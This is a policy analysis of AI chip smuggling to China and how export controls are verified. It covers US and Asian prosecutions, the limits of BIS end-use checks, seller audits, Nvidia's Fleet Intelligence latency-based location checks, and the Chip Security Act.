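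On May 10, 2025, agents learned that pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. Two days later, an undercover agent watched the goods being relabeled, and BIS then removed them. It eventually detained equipment worth about $30.3 million.

The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their return. They would lose that money if the boxes held the wrong goods, so they did not rely on the labels. Before paying, they sent six inspectors, who opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory and photographs. No public account describes a BIS check of AI servers that thorough.

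These searches took place inside the United States, so they were not end-use checks, and the agents had far more power than an officer abroad. They could detain goods, work undercover and examine the warehouse over several days. They also visited the Colorado address of a company named as the exporter and found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company. An officer in Malaysia could have made a similar visit to an address with the host country's consent, but could not have used the other methods.

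Hsu pleaded guilty. The two men accused of helping to relabel or recover the chips, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty.

The New Jersey discovery apparently depended on someone choosing to report it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the person had nothing to gain from doing so. He supports a bill to encourage people to report export violations and would like BIS to be able to pay them a share of the penalties. Such payments look like good value for AI chips, because a warehouse worker or driver can see relabeling on an ordinary day, whereas an export control officer usually visits on a day the buyer has prepared for.

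### ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor

The Los Angeles case comes closest to showing a check that worked. In August 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against two people linked to ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, accusing them of exporting GPUs to China from October 2022 to July 2025. It pointed to at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left because, EconoTimes reported, those destinations did not require licenses then.

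Reuters reported that one 2023 invoice, for about $28 million, named a customer in Singapore. According to the complaint, a US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given. An officer can make this kind of finding in an afternoon without opening a server, and it would normally lead to an unverified rating.

The officer's finding may have started the case or only supported one that agents had already opened. The date of the visit would help show how useful it was. If the officer reported the missing customer in 2023 and the exports continued until July 2025, somebody was slow to act. A visit made after agents had begun to investigate would have served its purpose by supporting their case.

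In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor served as the buyer of GPUs bound for China. The company had not completed any real-estate deals, according to EconoTimes. The Justice Department said in November 2025 that the defendants had exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips before agents stopped two further shipments, which included supercomputers with H100s.

Janford was a real-estate company, so an order for AI chips obviously did not suit its business. But an export control officer would never have visited it, because it was American. The Houston scheme also began with a sale inside the United States. In such cases BIS depends on the seller to question the buyer, or on its own agents to catch the goods before they leave the country. A visit abroad can help only if the export papers name a foreign company and someone decides to look for it.

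Payments are useful evidence in all three US cases. According to the Justice Department, ALX does not appear to have received money from the companies it supposedly supplied, but it received $1 million from a company in China. Janford's alleged network received nearly $3.9 million from China, and Hsu's company received at least $1.5 million from a Hong Kong logistics firm. Officers rarely see bank records on a visit, but a specialist could ask the exporter beforehand who paid, so the officer could ask about any payer other than the declared end user.

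### The cases in Taiwan and Singapore

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, EconoTimes reported. At eight chips each, those 74 servers would hold 592 accelerators. The B300 is newer than the B200 and too powerful for the case-by-case licensing that BIS now offers for the H200.

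Diversion can be partial. The remaining 56 servers may have reached the declared buyer, or the authorities may have stopped them. If they reached the buyer, an officer visiting without a list of all 130 could have seen dozens of genuine, working servers and left satisfied. BIS has an officer in Taipei, but no check is publicly known to have played a part in the case.

The Singapore fraud case began with an anonymous tip, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The article also reported that K. Shanmugam, the country's home affairs and law minister, said the investigation was independent and that no foreign government had requested it. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of deceiving Dell and Supermicro about who would use servers they obtained in 2024. The alleged offenses amount to more than $390 million, according to Chambers and Partners'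 *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a seller can be fraud under Singaporean law. This gives BIS a practical reason to collect detailed end-user statements even from buyers who need no license. If a buyer makes a false statement to an American server maker, local police may have grounds to search a building that US officers cannot enter without permission.

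### Why successful checks are less visible

No public record identifies an AI chip license that BIS refused because of an end-use check. Such refusals may have happened, though probably not often, since BIS made only 54 pre-license checks for all goods in fiscal 2025. BIS keeps applications confidential, a refused buyer usually has no reason to publicize the refusal, and there is nothing to prosecute because no chips are shipped.

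Suppose officers visit 100 prospective buyers and find that ten are fronts. BIS refuses all ten licenses, and the public hears nothing. An eleventh front passes its visit, resells its servers and is later named in an indictment. Anyone who judged the program from court records would count one failure and no successes. People could also overrate the program, because BIS can claim unseen successes without showing that there were any. The H200 buyer with the vacant office shows that at least one doubtful company got through.

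BIS publishes its Entity List additions but often gives only general reasons for them. Megaspeed is the only AI chip buyer known to have been added to the list after an end-use check. BIS has not disclosed what the check found, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the listing.

Public accounts of criminal cases can also omit a check that helped. Fox noted that the Houston affidavit includes only enough to show probable cause, not everything investigators know. The government disclosed the Megaspeed check 17 months afterward, and only by making an exception to its usual silence about open investigations. According to the joint statement, the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants with semiconductor smuggling in six investigations. Other checks may have contributed to those investigations.

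BIS could show its successes without naming anyone if it published a yearly count of its checks on AI chip buyers and how many of those checks led to a refused license, a listing or a criminal referral. Congress would learn more from these figures than from the total number of visits.

### When investigators find something and the case stalls

A check that uncovers diversion achieves little if officials do not act on it. On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) accused Commerce Department leaders of impeding investigations into chip smuggling. Dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators reportedly became so frustrated with Commerce Secretary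 Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

A former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", as Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026) reported. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department is not investigating Lutnick, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026).

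The government brought cases against 17 defendants, but that doesn't disprove the insiders' account. Six investigations are far fewer than dozens, and some of the six could have gone ahead because agents took them to the FBI. BIS also made about 400 more end-use checks in fiscal 2025 than the year before, but an agency can make more checks while doing less with the results. Without a list of the stalled cases and the reasons for each delay, outsiders can't tell how much was interference and how much was ordinary caution or a shortage of staff.

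In August 2025, two months after the end-use check, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents on the Megaspeed case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. This alarmed the agents, and some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might taint the case, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

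YAC News reports that someone at Commerce also told the agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and that the agents were separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in outside communications. Commerce has not said who gave the Nvidia instruction. Its investigators stopped work on the case in late 2025, and the Justice Department took over.

A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book and had not told them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. People familiar with the transfer told the New York Times that the case was moved to protect it from any appearance of influence. If so, the move was sensible, although it interrupted the work of the people who knew most about Megaspeed.

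Singapore's government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singaporean officers had taken part in the June check, and BIS depends on their cooperation for access to companies in Singapore. They have less reason to help with future checks if the United States does not share what it learns.

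Congress has been looking into Nvidia since at least April 2025, when the House Select Committee on China opened an investigation into its chip sales to China and Southeast Asia, The New York Times reported. On November 4, 2026, the chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing, according to Public Trust Tracker. Within days, he acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some US officials suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked Lutnick for records by December 1 on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and the committee has authorized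 a subpoena in case he does not appear.

Failures to detect diversion need different remedies from failures to act on it. Hsu's first shipment reached Hong Kong because nobody noticed it in time, and better targeting might have helped. At Megaspeed, Commerce noticed something in 2024 and sent agents in 2025, so more inspectors would not have shortened the wait for a listing. If the insiders are right about dozens of other cases, BIS would do more good by moving some of the money it now spends on new officers abroad to the agents who follow up those officers' reports, provided the agents' superiors let them work.

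### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. The public figures differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000 | An estimate from indirect evidence |
| The New York Times, 2025 | "Perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips | Expert opinion, with no published calculation |
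| C4ADS, 2026 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million from 2023 to 2025 | Individual shipments identified in trade records |

The research group C4ADS (2026) traced its 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments average $268,000 each, a little less than the price of one AI server. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips. That count is a minimum because it leaves out smugglers who falsify the records, as the Houston ring did with its "adapters".

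The CNAS range is more useful for thinking about the whole problem, but its upper end is more than ten times its lower end. At $30,000 each, the chips in its central estimate would be worth about $4.2 billion. The unnamed customer in the Supermicro case bought $2.5 billion of servers over two years, so a single large network could account for much of the total. The Megaspeed case shows how easily an estimate could go wrong. Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs, nearly the CNAS central estimate for a whole year, but investigators have not publicly established that any were diverted.

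None of these figures can give a miss rate for end-use checks. That would require a different calculation:

miss rate = diverting buyers that passed a check ÷ all diverting buyers that had a check

The number of smuggled chips alone doesn't show how often checks miss diversion. Suppose smugglers sent 140,000 chips to China from 350 sites (the site count is invented). If officers visited none of those sites, the checks missed nothing, and the failure was in choosing which sites to visit. If they visited 35 and became suspicious at 30, the miss rate would be 5 in 35, or about 14%, even though they had caught fewer than 9% of all the sites. If they visited the same 35 and passed them all, the miss rate would be 100%.

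The calculation would also have to exclude buyers that sold their servers only after the visit. Some smuggled chips have no foreign buyer to visit, because the exporter ships them under a false description or invents the customer.

BIS could calculate a rough miss rate from its own files. For every foreign buyer that investigators later prove diverted chips, it could look up whether an officer had visited, when, and how the supervisor rated the visit. The rate would be imprecise because there are only a handful of proven cases, and it would leave out smugglers who haven't been caught. It would still be better evidence than any estimate of the total number of smuggled chips.

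## What sellers' audits and electronic location checks add

BIS officers visit only a small share of the sites that hold exported accelerators, usually once each. Chipmakers and server makers can inspect some of the other sites because those sites belong to their customers. Software can also estimate a running chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message.

### What a seller has to know about its customer

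Under US rules, once a distributor or reseller has sold chips on, Nvidia or a server maker is liable only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). But under BIS guidance, a red flag creates a duty to ask questions, and a seller must not "self-blind" by avoiding information.

This standard works much better for a seller's direct customers than for the companies those customers supply. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and a few large distributors, which typically sell to many small resellers around the world. A chipmaker three sales away from the data center may know nothing about it, and if nothing looks odd, it has little legal reason to find out.

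Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises companies to do more than the minimum. The law firm suggests independently checking a buyer's power supply and payments, and using contracts that let the supplier audit the customer, suspend service and require cooperation with end-use checks.

Some background checks take minutes. ALX Solutions, the California company in the Los Angeles case, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it allegedly exported. Anyone selling it chips could have looked up that date in a company register and asked about it.

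Sellers also risk large penalties. In July 2025, a leading American supplier of chip design software agreed to pay a $95 million administrative penalty and forfeit $45 million over exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to Morrison Foerster. But that $140 million is less than 6% of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent on Supermicro servers. The law allows much larger fines, but how much sellers fear them probably depends on how often BIS imposes them.

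### What Nvidia inspects, and what changed in 2026

Nvidia sends staff to customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there, as it did at Megaspeed. In a statement of November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would continue these visits, which it calls post-shipment verifications, as BIS calls its own checks. It did not say how many visits it makes or how its staff test the servers. Supermicro is the best-documented example among server makers. Its audits of Company-1 did not stop the alleged diversion.

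Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (October 2026) reports that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. The Megaspeed case suggests one possible gap, since Commerce became suspicious of Megaspeed the year before Nvidia stopped selling to it, although Nvidia may have had doubts earlier.

Nvidia has since changed who oversees this work. On November 17, its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. In the November 30 statement, Nvidia announced the new position of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and a national security team under a new vice president. It was still considering outside candidates for the compliance job.

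The new posts will matter most if the people who hold them can block a sale permanently, since Supermicro's early holds on shipments to Company-1 did not last. Nvidia has not said whether its sales executives will be able to overrule the new compliance officer.

### Should sellers inspect their own customers?

Sellers have several advantages over BIS. They hold the lists of serial numbers, which an officer needs and often lacks. They also know which servers have been repaired, and their engineers may visit a data center to install or fix equipment when nobody has prepared for an inspection. A seller with audit rights in its contract can usually arrange a visit without asking the host government, though it must still obey local law. A customer that wants next year's chips also has a strong reason to let the seller in.

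The main problem with sellers' audits is that a seller loses money when its auditors find a violation. A thorough audit of Company-1 could have cost Supermicro hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Insiders can also undermine an audit by warning the buyer or choosing a friendly auditor, as prosecutors allege happened in August 2025.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, which would add inspectors without adding many government staff. No such system exists yet. It would work best if BIS assigned the auditor and received the report at the same time as the seller. If the seller chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient, which is the main weakness of company audits.

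Auditors could do some checks remotely, by directing a live video tour of the data center or by asking the buyer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective but video as only moderately effective, partly because a buyer could use AI to fake the feed.

Companies worry about the cost of audits and location checks. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis, argues that Commerce is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes ways to limit the burden. The concern is reasonable. Nvidia can easily afford a compliance department, but a small reseller that can't get a clear answer from BIS may turn away honest customers or stop checking properly. BIS could reduce the burden by requiring audits only at large sites, where a dishonest buyer could divert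 the most computing power.

### How a chip can show where it is

An electronic location check uses the same identity test that an officer could run on site, except that a distant computer runs it and times the reply. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
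3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chipmaker's records, which shows exactly which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion relies on the speed of light. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

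If a chip replies over fiber within 1 millisecond, it can be at most 100 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to Singapore over fiber in less than 26 milliseconds. A cautious program would allow for radio links, which carry signals about 50% faster than fiber, and would take a 1-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 150 km.

Network congestion, indirect cable routes and the chip's signing time all slow the reply, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

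This method is harder to fake than a location reported by GPS or an internet address, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If a smuggler moves a chip to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Johor to pass messages to it, the reply still has to travel from Shenzhen, so it arrives too late. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in the computer in Johor, or tamper with the trusted server.

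Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the location check's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen. But Singapore, southern Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam are so close together that the check might not show which country a chip is in, let alone which building.

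The software can repeat the check every day without warning the buyer, which is its main advantage over a visit. If the hypothetical operator in Johor passed its inspection in June and sold 40 of its 100 servers in July, their 320 chips would stop replying from Johor at once. A dummy server could never reply, however convincing its labels.

### What a location check leaves open

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The response times used to check its location would be the same in both cases. To enforce the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, BIS would still need customer contracts and billing records.

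The check also works only while a chip is switched on and connected. AI servers can run without an outside connection, so a competent smuggler would not let a chip in Shenzhen respond to a server in Singapore. BIS would therefore usually see a smuggled chip stop responding rather than appear in China, and a power failure, a broken cable or routine repairs could produce the same result.

Servers in storage also send no signal, so the lack of one doesn't disprove a buyer's claim that its servers are in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection, as Company-1 allegedly said of its dummies. A seller could require every server to reply at least once by a set date, perhaps six months after delivery. Servers that missed the date would be good candidates for a visit.

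US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can reveal a shipment's route while the servers are off, but a smuggler who repacks the servers may find them.

Coverage of older chips is another gap. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia's location software supports the signed identity reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the H100 and H200, including any H200s that reach China under license. The limit may lie more in the software than in the chips, since *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s.

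### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The company confirmed that the software could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). EconoTimes's *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software combines server data with response times.

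Until November 2026, customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia now says it will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) based outside the United States to use it. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, so cost should not be much of an obstacle. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

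Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That makes it a large test of the software, but the number is small for policing exports, since Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000. The requirement also leaves out buyers that don't describe themselves as cloud companies, so a smuggler could pose as a manufacturer or a research institute that wants the servers for its own use.

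Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify their chips for BIS audits, and has not said whether BIS will see the data at other times. If only the customer sees that 320 chips have stopped reporting, a dishonest customer will say nothing, though an honest one will investigate. To catch diversion by dishonest customers, Nvidia or BIS would need to receive the alert directly.

### The Chip Security Act

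Congress may make location checks mandatory. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, which would require chipmakers to build location-verification technology into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce more choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text, which would give Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. Periodic on-site audits count as such a mechanism, so Commerce could comply without requiring any electronic check. Relying on audits alone would require a visit to every site that received the chips, and BIS has far too few officers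 for that.

Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare for each one. The objection is sound, and the Supermicro allegations describe such preparation. Commerce could fix much of this in its own rules by having auditors choose dates and serial numbers at random, although host governments could still insist on advance notice for visits by US officials.

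In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former chip designer, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America reported that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says Nvidia has also called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The Fund argues that the trade associations have set an impossible condition by demanding that the technology be proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it.

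Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that the software can run on large numbers of chips. But most of the 100,000 chips presumably belong to customers who chose to use it, so its success so far shows little about how well it would withstand a smuggler trying to defeat it.

Proposals also differ on whether a chip in the wrong place should stop working. In 2025, Foster wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. The original draft of the Chip Security Act did not require a kill switch, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes extra hardware that could act on its own against a chip outside its permitted area. Disabling chips would make stolen ones less useful, but a fault or a hacker could also shut down an honest customer's data center. A system that only reports locations avoids that danger, but someone has to act on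 the reports.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In November 2026, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether his endorsement covers the Chip Security Act.

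### Visits, audits and electronic checks compared

| | Government visit | Seller's audit | Electronic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Roughly $4,400 each, paid by the government | Perhaps similar, paid by the seller | Some cost to set up, then very little per check |
| Frequency | Often once per site, if at all | As often as the contract allows | Daily or more often, while the chip is online |
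| Host government's consent | Needed | Usually not needed | Usually not needed, but a government could ban or block the software |
| Resistance to fakes | Weak if the officer reads only labels, strong if the servers run | The same, but insiders may help the buyer | Strong while the chip's key stays secret |
| Main blind spot | Everything after the visit | What the seller would rather not find | Chips that are switched off or offline |

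CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and checks based on response times. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. This result is good evidence that the electronic method is cheaper, even if some of the assumptions are wrong. But Feldgoise said the method has serious limitations and recommended supplementing it with inspections, especially to follow up on alerts.

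CSET judged that only physical inspections and timing checks are secure enough to rely on. It rejected inspections of mailed-in chips on security grounds, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests highly. They may disagree partly because they apply different standards. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can evade it.

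### How an alert could direct an officer

BIS could not send an officer to inspect every chip that stops responding to location checks. If accelerators fail at about 5% a year, as CNAS estimated for the A100, about 5,000 of every 100,000 chips would fail each year, almost three times the number of post-shipment verifications BIS made in fiscal 2025.

Many chips going silent together is much more informative than one going silent. The imaginary data center in Johor has 800 chips and should lose fewer than one a week to breakdowns, so breakdowns can't explain 320 going silent in the same week. A specialist could first ask the operator what happened and ask the electricity company whether there was a power cut. If the servers stayed silent, the specialist could ask the operator to reconnect them or show them on live video. An officer would travel there only if the answers were unconvincing.

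The alert would also make the visit quicker and more revealing. The officer could bring the serial numbers of the 40 silent servers and ask to see those, instead of choosing 59 at random.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a region has 100 large sites, five of which have secretly sold servers, and officers have time for 20 visits. If they chose sites at random, they would expect to visit one of the five. If alerts pointed to 16 sites, including four of the five, officers could visit all 16 and still have four visits left. Alerts could therefore be very useful even if three-quarters of them were false.

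BIS should use the four remaining visits to inspect randomly chosen sites with no alerts. A smuggler who has learned to fool the software will look like an honest customer, so inspectors might otherwise never visit.
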